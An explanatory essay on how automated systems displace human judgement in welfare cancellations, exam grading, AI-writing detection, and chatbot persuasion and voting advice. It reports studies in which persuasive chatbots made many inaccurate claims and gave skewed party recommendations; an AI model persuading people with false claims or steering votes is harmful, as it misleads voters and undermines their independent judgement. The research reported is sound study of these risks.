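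The record would have shown that an official took part in the job seeker's case. She made a real decision about his excuse, but the software determined whether he should lose his income. In home care, officials have an override button, but the rules forbid them to use it for this purpose. For job seekers, the law gave officials a choice, but the software gave them no way to exercise it.

The error arose because others wrongly assumed that the employment department staff who drafted the new law knew how the automation worked. The drafters wanted to avoid costly changes to existing systems. Nobody noticed the error from April 2022 until September 2023, when outside lawyers found it while advising on something else. The department then took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations. Routine quality checks had also missed the error, according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law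 for Thousands*. If those checks compared each case with what the software was meant to do, every unlawful cancellation would have passed.

Published counts of the people affected differ tenfold. IDM gives 9,642, but other accounts give 964, and the larger figure may be a misprint. Both figures cover people whose payments the system cancelled unlawfully. Some of them might have lost the money even if an official had considered their circumstances, but nobody can now say how many, because officials never formed a view on their cases.

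The Ombudsman concluded in 2025 that the agencies' actions were "contrary to law". The employment department accepted his recommendations, began reviewing each case and paying compensation, and promised not to resume automatic cancellations until its systems complied with the law. Officials can restore discretion lost in this way without new legislation, because the existing legislation already provides for it. But someone has to check the software against the law whenever either changes, which nobody did for 17 months.

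### No official in the individual case

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a program called MiDAS to look for fraud. The program compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records. When the two didn't match, it sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking once they found work. If they didn't reply in time, the program could record a finding of fraud, and the agency would demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

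Fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch between two records nor an unanswered message shows that someone meant to deceive. The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement, and concluded that about 93 per cent were not fraud, though some of those claimants may still have been overpaid by mistake. An official who read 20 of these cases at random could have expected to find 18 or 19 wrong. The agency stopped the automated findings in 2015. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

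Robodebt made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Australia pays benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered the whole year, so the program spread the annual figure evenly across fortnights. A man who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. His truthful reports of no income while he was unemployed would look false, and he could receive a debt notice that no official had reviewed. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on this averaging was unlawful. It later agreed to refund more than A$700 million, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

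Egan reports that Monique Ryan, an independent member of Parliament, asked the aged care minister in February 2026 whether his reforms were "robo aged care". Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* argues that the comparison doesn't quite work, because an assessor still sits down with each older person. That difference matters, because an assessor would have asked the man when he earned his A$26,000, and his debt would have disappeared. But an assessor could do nothing for a woman whose level of care is too low even though her recorded answers are all correct.

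## Marks and misconduct flags: when a measurement is already the verdict

In Australian home care, an official at least signs off on the level that the formula produces. When a computer marks an exam, there may be no such step, because the mark takes effect as soon as the exam board releases it.

A risk score estimates something about a defendant, and a judge must still decide what to do. But if the pass mark is 60 and a student gets 59, she has failed, and nobody then decides whether 59 should count as a failure. The people who wrote the questions and set the pass mark made decisions that affected her, but without seeing her work. The mark is often the only decision about the work itself, and universities and employers then treat the grade as a fact about her.

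Measuring an essay means judging it against criteria such as whether the argument is convincing, so an exam board that leaves the measuring to a machine gives up the judgement too. A speed camera's reading can also settle a case, but a car has a speed whether or not anyone measures it, and a second device can check the first. Marking with no examiner involved is full automation. When an examiner confirms the marks without reading the essays, it is a case of displaced authority, because nothing a student wrote could lead her to change the result.

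### The grades of 2020

On 18 March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. According to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, students would instead receive the grade they would most likely have achieved. A-levels are the exams that most university applicants in England take at 18.

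Teachers sent the exam boards a grade for each student and a ranking of everyone taking the subject at the school. The A-level grades they submitted were around 12 percentage points higher than the previous year's results, Camden reported in the trade newspaper FE Week. Ofqual had designed a formula to bring these grades into line with earlier years.

For each subject at each school, the formula started with the distribution of grades that students had achieved there in the previous three years. It adjusted this distribution if the new students had done better or worse than their predecessors in earlier exams. It then assigned the resulting grades in the teachers' rank order. Except in small classes, it did not use the grades that teachers had proposed to assign the results.

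An invented class of 20 shows the effect. To keep it simple, suppose that these students did as well in earlier exams as the 60 who came before them:

| Grade | Past results (60 students) | Grades available to this year's 20 | Grades the teacher proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Six students, including Priya, get a lower grade than their teacher proposed. The teacher ranked her third and proposed an A, but there are only two As, so she gets a B. Excellent essays could help her only if they persuaded the teacher to rank her higher, and then one of the two students above her would lose an A. The student ranked last gets an E because one in 20 of the school's earlier students did.

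In England, the exam boards lowered nearly 40 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed, usually by one grade. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades because they had too few past results for the formula to use, and somewhat larger ones got a blend of the teachers' grades and the formula's. This helped private schools, which more often teach small classes. Yet Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) found similar adjustments across social groups overall. Both can be true because many well-off students attend large state schools. Better-off students lost more at the top two grades and less at lower grades.

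The boards had a good reason to use some formula, because accepting teachers' grades would have given students with optimistic teachers an advantage over students with strict ones. The formula was also a reasonable way to forecast how many As a school would get. But it could not identify which students would have surprised their teachers in the exam, and an exam gives every student the chance to do that.

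Standardisation "did not command public confidence", according to *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, a later government study. Ministers backed down four days after students received their A-level results. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that each student got the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. The formula could then raise a teacher's grade but not lower it, so Priya would have had her A.

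### Training a program on human marks

Automated essay scoring, unlike the 2020 formula, at least uses what the student wrote. Examiners mark a sample of answers, and a program then learns which features of the text best predict their marks and uses them to score new answers. In older systems, designers choose the features, such as sentence length or range of vocabulary, and experts can trace how each mark arose. Newer systems use a neural network that learns its own features, so even experts can't easily explain a mark (Williamson, 2026, *Principles of AI use in marking*). The essays in this field are typically only about 300 words long, and the systems usually score the quality of the writing more than its content.

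Texas uses such a program for its state school tests, STAAR. After a redesign, the tests had six to seven times as many written answers. Developers trained the program on 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. Officials told the San Antonio Report that human scoring of every answer would have cost $15 million to $20 million.

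The program scores every answer first, and at least 25 per cent then go to human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency. Some go because the program's confidence is low. Suppose the threshold is 70 per cent. If the program estimates a 90 per cent chance that a human would give an essay three points, the essay stays with the program. If it estimates a 48 per cent chance of two points and a 44 per cent chance of three, the essay goes to a person. Answers that are very short, mostly copied, off-topic or in another language also go to a person, as ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* explains to Texas schools.

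The state's own study of the spring 2024 tests, Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, found that every question met its standards in a random sample of answers. The program did badly on answers it had marked as low-confidence, which the agency took as a good sign that it was sending difficult answers to people. That is a fair reading, but it leaves out essays that the program scores confidently and wrongly. If the program scored 75,000 essays alone and made a serious mistake on one in 200, 375 students would have a seriously wrong mark on an essay that nobody had read. The state could estimate the number of such essays from a random sample, but it would find only those that happened to be in the sample.

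Some states rely less on human scorers. ClassCloud, an education newsletter, reports that machines alone scored about 90 per cent of the essays in New Jersey's state tests in one recent year.

### A zero that should have been a six

In July 2025, a third-grade teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some of her school's essay scores looked wrong. The scores were preliminary results from the state tests, known as MCAS, which Massachusetts sends to school districts so that they can query them. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, a district assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. Two of the scores were off by one or two points. The third essay had scored zero out of seven, and she gave it six, according to Briefly's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*.

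The state's contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays by early August. Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays had received wrong scores because of what the state called a temporary technical issue. That is about one in 535. The state described this as one or two students in each of the 145 affected districts, but the average is nearly ten essays per district.

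The rate is low, and human scorers might well have done worse. But the error came to light only because a teacher knew what her pupils could do, which is less reassuring. *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, a critical blog post by Kang, claims that people look at only 10 per cent of the essays. If those were chosen at random, they would include about 140 of the 1,400 bad scores, scattered among 75,000 essays. Human and machine scores often differ by a point or so, and 140 larger gaps would be easy to overlook unless someone searched for them. ClassCloud reports that Crocker-Roberge later reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the program had taken points from children who quoted the passage without quotation marks.

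### Agreement and validity

Companies usually defend marking software by showing how often it agrees with human markers. The figure can mislead even as a measure of agreement. Suppose that 70 per cent of essays deserve two points out of three. A program that gave every essay two points, without using a word of the text, would agree with a perfect marker 70 per cent of the time. Statisticians therefore often correct for chance with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

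κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the program that always gives two points, this is (0.70 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.

A high kappa still wouldn't show that the marks are valid, meaning that they reflect the skill the exam is supposed to test. Good essays tend to be longer, so a program that mainly counted words could agree with examiners quite often. Once teachers realised this, they could train students to write more, and marks would rise without the writing improving. Nobody could predict this from the earlier agreement figures. Williamson argues more generally that agreement with human marks is not enough, and that the evidence a program needs depends on its purpose. A program meant to improve on human marking, for example, would fail if it always agreed with human markers.

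General-purpose language models can mark an essay from written instructions, without any sample of human marks, so they are easy to set up for a new exam. But Williamson notes that they may mark the same answer differently on different occasions, and that the confidence they report doesn't necessarily match how often they are right. A system like the one in Texas depends on that match because it uses confidence to decide which essays a person will read. Williamson also cites studies in which the quality of AI marking varied between demographic groups, and concludes that the evidence doesn't support a general case for using AI in high-stakes marking, so the case would have to be made separately for each exam.

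The industry is more optimistic. The eAA, a trade association for digital assessment, reports that officials from exam authorities and ministries around the world widely agreed at its 2026 roundtable that AI could improve assessment, given robust evidence and appropriate governance. It says human oversight should be part of using AI responsibly, not "a reason to avoid innovation".

### Human markers disagree too

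Supporters of automated marking can also point out that human marks are unreliable. In 2018, Ofqual published figures on how likely candidates in England were to receive the "definitive" grade, the one senior examiners' marks would have produced. The probability was 0.96 for one mathematics qualification but only 0.52 for one in English language and literature.

These figures weaken any argument that compares software with an ideal examiner. They also suggest how a program might do better than the people it learns from. If one examiner is harsh and another generous, a program trained on thousands of their marks may mark close to the average. Most of these systems also give the same answer the same mark every time.

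Errors that always go the same way can do more harm than errors that vary. Suppose a student writes three papers, and three examiners misjudge them by +3, −2 and +1 marks. Her total is two marks too high. If a program instead takes two marks off each paper because of some feature of her style, she loses six. Students who write like her also lose six, wherever they live. Exam boards can catch some of a human marker's quirks by having a second person mark a sample, but a second run of the same program would repeat the mistake.

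The figures also make it harder to judge a program by its agreement with people. In the English qualification, a program could disagree with an examiner on many essays and be right in half of those cases. Checking this would mean sending the disputed essays to a panel of senior examiners.

### What regulators allow

Ofqual does not allow exam boards to use AI as the sole marker. One reason is that its rules define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" (Gateway Qualifications, *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*). Ofqual (2024) also cited the risk of bias, inaccuracy and unexplained marks. In January 2026, Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* called AI promising for training markers and checking their work, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Ofqual updated its policy that July but said its approach remained the same,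 according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

Ofqual's definition of AI excludes computer marking that can only apply rules set by human experts. That makes sense for multiple-choice papers, but the 2020 formula was also fixed in advance, so a rule about AI alone would not have covered it.

The word "sole" leaves the same gap as a literal reading of "solely" in the GDPR, because an exam board could let a program mark every script and have a person glance at the results. Williamson recognises this problem and describes the amount of human involvement required as "a key regulatory question". More careful checking would use up the time that the software was supposed to save.

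By November 2026, the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the exam boards, had issued guidance that lets teachers use chatbots such as ChatGPT when they mark coursework, according to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*. The JCQ said AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking. Will Van Reyk, a director at a London school, called the guidance preposterous. He objected that teachers had no training in marking with AI, could use any chatbot they liked, and had no evidence that general chatbots mark fairly.

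His last objection is the strongest, but when a teacher sees the chatbot's mark matters as much as which chatbot she uses. A teacher who would have given an essay 12 out of 20 may enter 15 after seeing the chatbot's 16 (a weight of advice of 0.75), and believe that the mark is her own. If she writes down 12 first, seeing the gap prompts her to look again. A rule against "primary" use means little until someone tests for this influence. Exam boards could do so by giving teachers old coursework with suggested marks that are randomly too high or too low, much as courts could with old motions.

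### When a probability becomes an accusation

An AI-writing detector's flag is a guess about how a student produced an essay, whereas a mark is a judgement of the essay itself. The text alone may not show whether the guess is right.

Developers train a detector on examples of human and machine writing, and it estimates which of the two a new text resembles. Turnitin, whose detector many universities have used, reports the percentage of a document that it classes as machine-written. A score of 100 per cent therefore means that the program classed the whole text as machine-written, not that the student is certain to have cheated.

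To know how likely that is, one also needs to know how many students cheat. Imagine 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 200. A detector catches 80 per cent of those, which is 160. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9,800 honest essays, which is 98. Of the 258 students with a flag, 98 are innocent, or 38 per cent. In general,

P(AI wrote it | flag) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of essays that AI wrote, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest essays that it wrongly flags. If AI had written 1,000 of the 10,000 essays, only 90 of 890 flags would be false, or about 10 per cent. The detector is the same in both cases, so a lecturer who knows only that its error rate is 1 per cent can't tell what a flag means.

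The 1 per cent is realistic as an average. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* reports a false-positive rate of 0.7 per cent on 800,000 papers from before 2019, when students could hardly have used AI to write them. But some students face a much higher risk. Archer Law mentions a widely cited study in which earlier detectors wrongly flagged up to 61 per cent of essays by non-native English speakers and almost none by native speakers, though the figure may not hold for current detectors.

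A flag is a reasonable prompt to ask a student some questions. It becomes a verdict if the university treats it as proof of misconduct unless she can show otherwise. That is a presumptive default like the ones in bail courts, except that the accused must overcome it. She may have drafts and notes that show how the essay developed. But if she wrote it in one sitting and saved one file, she may have nothing to show even if she is innocent.

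### Six months at Australian Catholic University

In 2024, Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct, about 90 per cent of them involving AI. In one case, reported by Bergin (2025), a nursing student named Madeleine received an email headed "Academic Integrity Concern" while she was on her final placement and applying for jobs. The investigation took six months. During that time her transcript was marked "results withheld", which could have kept her from getting a graduate job, according to Y94 (2025).

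NDTV reports that students had to prove their innocence while the university's case rested on a single AI-generated report. Turnitin had warned that its detector should not be the sole basis for action against a student. The university called the figures "substantially overstated" and said it had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation. It stopped using the detector in March 2025.

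The dismissals show that people at the university sometimes overruled the flag. They don't show that the other three-quarters were guilty, because if students had to disprove the accusation, some innocent students would have failed to do so. Students like Madeleine also faced consequences long before anyone decided whether the flag was right.

Washington State University dropped Turnitin's detector too. It had used the detector on 148,547 pieces of work in autumn 2024, and calculated that a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would mean almost 1,485 wrong flags (Washington State University, 2026). The true number would be somewhat lower, because this calculation assumes that nearly all the work was honest. Its hearing boards had also cleared the student in 33 per cent of AI cases between 2023 and 2025 because the accusation rested only on a detector. The instructors who sent them those cases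 had apparently deferred to the detector, but the boards kept their authority by requiring evidence that the flag could not supply.

Even a good written policy may not stop staff from treating a flag as evidence of misconduct. The University of Melbourne tells staff that a Turnitin report alone is not a sufficient basis for an allegation. But students and tutors told its student magazine, Farrago, that the distinction between a flag and evidence is often unclear in practice.

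### What courts and ombudsmen have done

Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay that Turnitin gave an AI score of 100 per cent. Two other detectors classed it as human writing, according to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026). The university found him guilty and rejected his appeal. On 28 January 2026, state judge Randy Sue Marber called these decisions "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear his record, as Newsday reported. The administrator who made the original finding had also handled the appeal, according to the law firm LCW. An administrator who has already decided that a flag is enough evidence is unlikely to correct that mistake on appeal.

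Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports that the student ombudsman for England and Wales has upheld similar complaints. In one case, the university "didn't properly consider" the student's evidence, including essay plans, and found no misconduct when it reconsidered the case. Another student had received a zero after using Grammarly, a writing assistant that the student believed the rules allowed. The detector may have been right that software had shaped that text, but whether the student had cheated depended on what the rules allowed and what the student understood, which no detector measures.

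GradPilot, a commercial site, counts one clear victory for a student in the American courts, two for schools and three pending cases. It says that every decision so far has depended on whether the school's process was fair, and that no court has found a detector unlawful in itself. A university that holds a proper hearing and considers the student's drafts may therefore still give weight to a flag. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) similarly says exam boards should treat detection tools as "sources of evidence rather than as sole determinants".

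Detectors may also become less useful as evidence. Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, warned in November 2026 that AI is "getting better at covering its own tracks", according to LBC's *Pupils who use AI to complete coursework face ‘life-altering’ penalties, Ofqual says*. He thinks teachers who know a pupil's earlier work are the best defence, and has suggested linking coursework to a written or spoken exam. An examiner who asks a student to explain a paragraph of her coursework learns something that neither reading the text nor running a detector could reveal, and the student gets a chance to answer before anyone has accused her.

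## Persuasion and deference in civic life

Determining whether a chatbot decided a person's vote would require knowing how she reached her choice and what could still have changed it. Nobody may make her explain it, although an examiner can ask a student to explain her coursework.

### Weighing reasons or taking an answer

Persuading a voter means giving her reasons that she weighs along with whatever else she knows. A voter defers when she treats an answer as settled because of its source.

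Suppose a town votes on whether to build a bypass. Ana asks a chatbot about the plan, reads that 900 lorries a day pass the primary school, weighs this against the cost, and votes yes. Ben asks the chatbot how to vote, and votes yes because it tells him to. If a neighbour had mentioned that the council banned lorries from the school's street last year, Ana would have had to think again, because she would have lost one of her reasons. Ben would have had nothing to reconsider, since his only reason was the chatbot's answer.

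The chatbot replaced Ben's judgement but not Ana's. A different answer might have changed either vote, but only Ana would have responded to other evidence. Ben treated the chatbot as an epistemic authority, which can be reasonable. A union member who votes as her union recommends also defers, and she may know much more about the union's record than about trade policy. But an election is supposed to collect many people's judgements, and if 50,000 people defer to the same chatbot recommendation, the count includes one judgement 50,000 times.

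Now suppose everything Ana reads is true, but the chatbot lists five facts in favour of the bypass and omits that the road would cross a flood plain. She weighs the five facts and votes yes. She has a fair complaint, because she would have wanted to know about the flood plain, but she still used her judgement. If an opponent's leaflet had mentioned flooding, she would have weighed that too.

The line is harder to draw if Ana gets all her information about the bypass from the chatbot. Read literally, the earlier definition of displaced authority might cover her, since she could not realistically have come across contrary evidence. But the definition was meant to pick out people who lack the power or the willingness to change their minds, and Ana has both. She has lost control over her evidence. It makes sense to keep her case apart from Ben's because they need different remedies. A second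 source of information would help Ana, while Ben would first need a reason to start weighing what he reads.

### How far a chatbot can move opinions

Researchers have recently run three large sets of experiments on political persuasion by chatbots. The largest is reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025). In it, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. On average, the models moved opinion 9.4 points towards the side they argued for. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved it an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at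 the start. With that combination, 30 per cent of the factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

A study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, tested whether a chatbot could change voters' support for candidates. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and support for the candidate it argued for rose by about two to three points on a 100-point scale (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The effect reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the chat concerned a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. People usually hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about psychedelics,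 which may explain the difference.

A third group tested language models against skilled persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (a preprint that first appeared in June as "AI systems out-persuade expert humans"), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Coaching the debaters against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace, about 50 words every 90 seconds. Without that limit, the AI wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead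 of 12.

The preprint also tested behaviour by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than people who had chatted about a neutral topic, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

Most of the movement in opinion did not last:

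| Experiments | Participants | Effect straight after the chat | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 in the UK | 9.4 points in the average condition | 36 to 42% of one model's effect left after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Over 2,300 in the US | 2 to 3 points | About a third left after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 across four studies | 12.9 points among those who answered again later | 1.9 points after five to ten months |

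By the last follow-up, the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation decision about four and a half months later.

### Why a change of attitude isn't deference

All three groups measured changes in attitudes or behaviour, but none measured deference. Someone who moves from 40 to 55 on a scale may have weighed the claims she read, or may have assumed that anyone with so many facts must be right.

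Some evidence suggests that people were weighing reasons. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to use stories or appeal to moral values. Conversations with more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive. If participants had accepted whatever a computer recommended, its reasons should have mattered less.

Participants were poor at judging the claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues say people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A typical 14-minute conversation contained 37 claims, or one every 23 seconds, which is enough time to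 read each claim but hardly enough to check it.

Trust in the source seems to matter as well. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. It had the same general instructions each time, so the difference probably came from how people saw it. That alone isn't deference, since people can discount a source they distrust and still weigh what it says. Participants in the 2026 contest with debaters weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. Some may have guessed, but the results can't show that people deferred to a machine because it was a machine.

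Researchers could separate persuasion from deference by keeping the recommendation the same and changing the reasons. Some voters would get good arguments for the bypass, some bad ones, and some only the word "yes". If all three groups changed their views by the same amount, they would be deferring. The researchers could then tell half of each group about the ban on lorries and see who reconsidered. Shaw and Nave came closer to this in their work on cognitive surrender, because they planted wrong answers, but their questions had right answers, which most political questions lack.

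Participants are also likely to be more attentive than voters. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that people would keep up long, demanding political conversations outside a survey, and Vargiu and Nai note that voters meet many competing messages and can ignore any of them. Participants in the Lin experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), which might make them warier than someone who thinks she is only asking for information. Participants in the Hackenburg study, however, stayed for seven exchanges on average, although they could have left after two with their full fee. But even people who enjoy arguing with a chatbot in a paid survey might delete a campaign's text message unread, so effects in real campaigns are probably a good deal smaller.

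This objection is much stronger against persuasion than against deference. The AI in the 2026 contest wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, and few voters would read that much about housing policy. But a voter who wouldn't might still ask a chatbot which party to vote for, and she might be more inclined to accept the answer because she doesn't want to read about the alternatives.

### Messages that nobody reads before they go out

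Campaigns can let software choose the wording, audience and timing of their messages. In a 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues write that campaigns already send billions of texts each election cycle, and that volunteers use special platforms to hold two-way conversations with large numbers of voters. They say only that campaigns and covert influence operations "reportedly" use AI for such conversations.

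The best evidence on machine-chosen wording comes from the 2025 experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would move a person's opinion. At every turn, the software generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This increased the effect of two openly available models by 2.3 points, from a base of 7.3, but increased the effect of the most advanced commercial models by only about 0.6 points. Campaign staff using this method could not approve messages beforehand, because each reply depends on what the voter has just written.

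Staff could, in principle, read every one-way message. Suppose a campaign generates 200,000 individual texts. Reading them at ten seconds each would take one person more than 550 hours, or about 14 working weeks, so the manager reads 50 and approves the batch. If one text in 1,000 contains a false claim about the opponent, 200 voters will receive one, and the manager has only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing an example. The software has then displaced the manager's authority over the wording, but not necessarily the voters' judgement, since they can weigh a machine's message like any other.

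None of these researchers observed a campaign that approved machine-chosen messages in bulk, so this fear is plausible but unconfirmed. The effects of using machines to match messages to their audience are better documented, and they look smaller than many people expected after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a company claimed to have swung votes with individually tailored messages. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that most scholars believe tailoring works, and predicts that language models will remove much of its cost. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the much larger Science experiments, giving the model information about the participant added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Even that might matter to a campaign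 in a close race. None of the experiments varied the timing of a message, so they provide no evidence about software that decides when to send one.

Public agencies also run persuasive campaigns, such as those against smoking. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites an analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people, in which AI and human communicators did not differ in their effect on attitudes or behaviour. The analysis covered many kinds of communication, including newscasts, so it doesn't contradict the later finding that the newest models beat debaters in long conversations. It suggests that an agency gains little persuasive power just by having AI write its leaflets. Staff who use AI this way may still lose track of what they have told the public.

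### Asking a chatbot which party to vote for

Ben's way of voting is now plausible. Before the 2025 parliamentary election, AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, reported on a Dutch survey in which about one in ten people were likely to ask AI for voting advice. The share was 17.2 per cent among people aged 18 to 34 and 5.9 per cent among those aged 55 and over.

A week before that election, the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a test of the advice such voters would get. It compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established voting aids in which a voter responds to a fixed list of political statements and a formula compares the responses with the parties' positions. According to *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56 per cent of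 cases, whatever the user had asked. One chatbot did so in more than 80 per cent of cases. AlgoSoc reports that several other parties hardly ever came first, even for voters whose positions matched theirs perfectly.

The 56 per cent figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the two parties should have come first. They had won 62 of the 150 seats (41 per cent) at the previous election, so the chatbots would have favoured them too often even if the test voters had mirrored the electorate. If the test gave every party an equal share of voters, the distortion was far greater. TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog* reports that the authority did not think anyone had biased the chatbots on purpose and attributed the results to the way they work.

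The authority ran another test before the 2026 Dutch municipal elections, using ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok. The chatbots systematically overlooked local parties, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator warns AI chatbots ignore local parties ahead of municipal elections*. Local parties probably have much less text online than national ones, so a model may have learned little about them. Other companies had built voting aids on top of language models, and local journalists found that one aid recommended parties that weren't standing. The Dutch government told parliament in a written answer that such aids remained unreliable even with very strict instructions, and that the data-protection authority and the association of municipalities had both strongly advised against using them (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

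Danish researchers had similar results with different chatbots and parties. They put questions from a newspaper's candidate test for the 2022 general election to several models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. All of the most popular chatbots favoured certain parties when asked whom to vote for, and they tended towards the centre or the left of centre, according to University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). The Dutch chatbots had often chosen the far right, so the tests don't show a consistent lean, and a voter can't correct for a bias that changes with the country and the model.

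These tests show what answers voters would get, but not how many voters would follow them. Suppose ten million people vote in a country with 150 seats in parliament, one in ten voters asks a chatbot, and one in five of those who ask follows its recommendation. That makes 200,000 votes, enough for three seats. Some of these people would have voted the same way anyway, so the chatbot would change fewer than three seats. A researcher could measure how readily people defer by randomly varying the recommendations, as in the tests suggested for judges, but in an invented election to avoid swaying a real one.

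A voter can defer to StemWijzer as well, by voting for whichever party it ranks first. But she can see each statement and how each party responded to it, so if she disagrees with her top party about pensions, she can find that out and has a reason to reconsider. A chatbot can help in a similar way if she asks it to set out two parties' pension plans and then checks its answer against their manifestos. Asking it which party to vote for is riskier, because the answer may contain nothing she can check.

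### Officials who read summaries of the public

Machines can also come between officials and what citizens tell them. The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, in which anyone may comment on a proposed policy, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. The officials who decide the policy are formally supposed to consider the responses, but they usually read a summary.

A government team has built a tool called Consult to produce the summaries. It first looks for common themes in all the responses to a question, and officials can edit the list. A language model then assigns one or more themes to each response, and officials count how often each theme appears. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool on a live Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as fillers. Six expert reviewers saw the themes Consult had assigned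 to each response and could change them.

The evaluation scores agreement with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted, and R is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult assigned. If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer decides on A, B and C, then P is 1, R is 2/3, and F1 is 0.8. The average F1 was 0.76, and reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60 per cent of responses. In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and agreed exactly on 62 per cent of responses.

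The reviewers do not seem to have rubber-stamped the results. They changed the results for 40 per cent of responses, and although the median check took 23 seconds, most responses were short. Responses checked in less than five seconds averaged 12 words and those that took more than a minute averaged 138, whereas Ruth, the hypothetical caseworker, spends 20 seconds on every file. But the reviewers saw Consult's themes before choosing their own, and nobody sorted the same responses without the tool, so the evaluation can't show how far Consult influenced them.

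In Makinson and colleagues' own illustration, Consult and the reviewers ranked the top two themes in opposite order. Consult counted theme A 318 times and theme B 277 times, while the reviewers counted A 250 times and B 329 times. A minister who asked for the public's main concern would have got a different answer from each. Makinson and colleagues consider the remaining differences unimportant because they hardly changed the ranking of themes.

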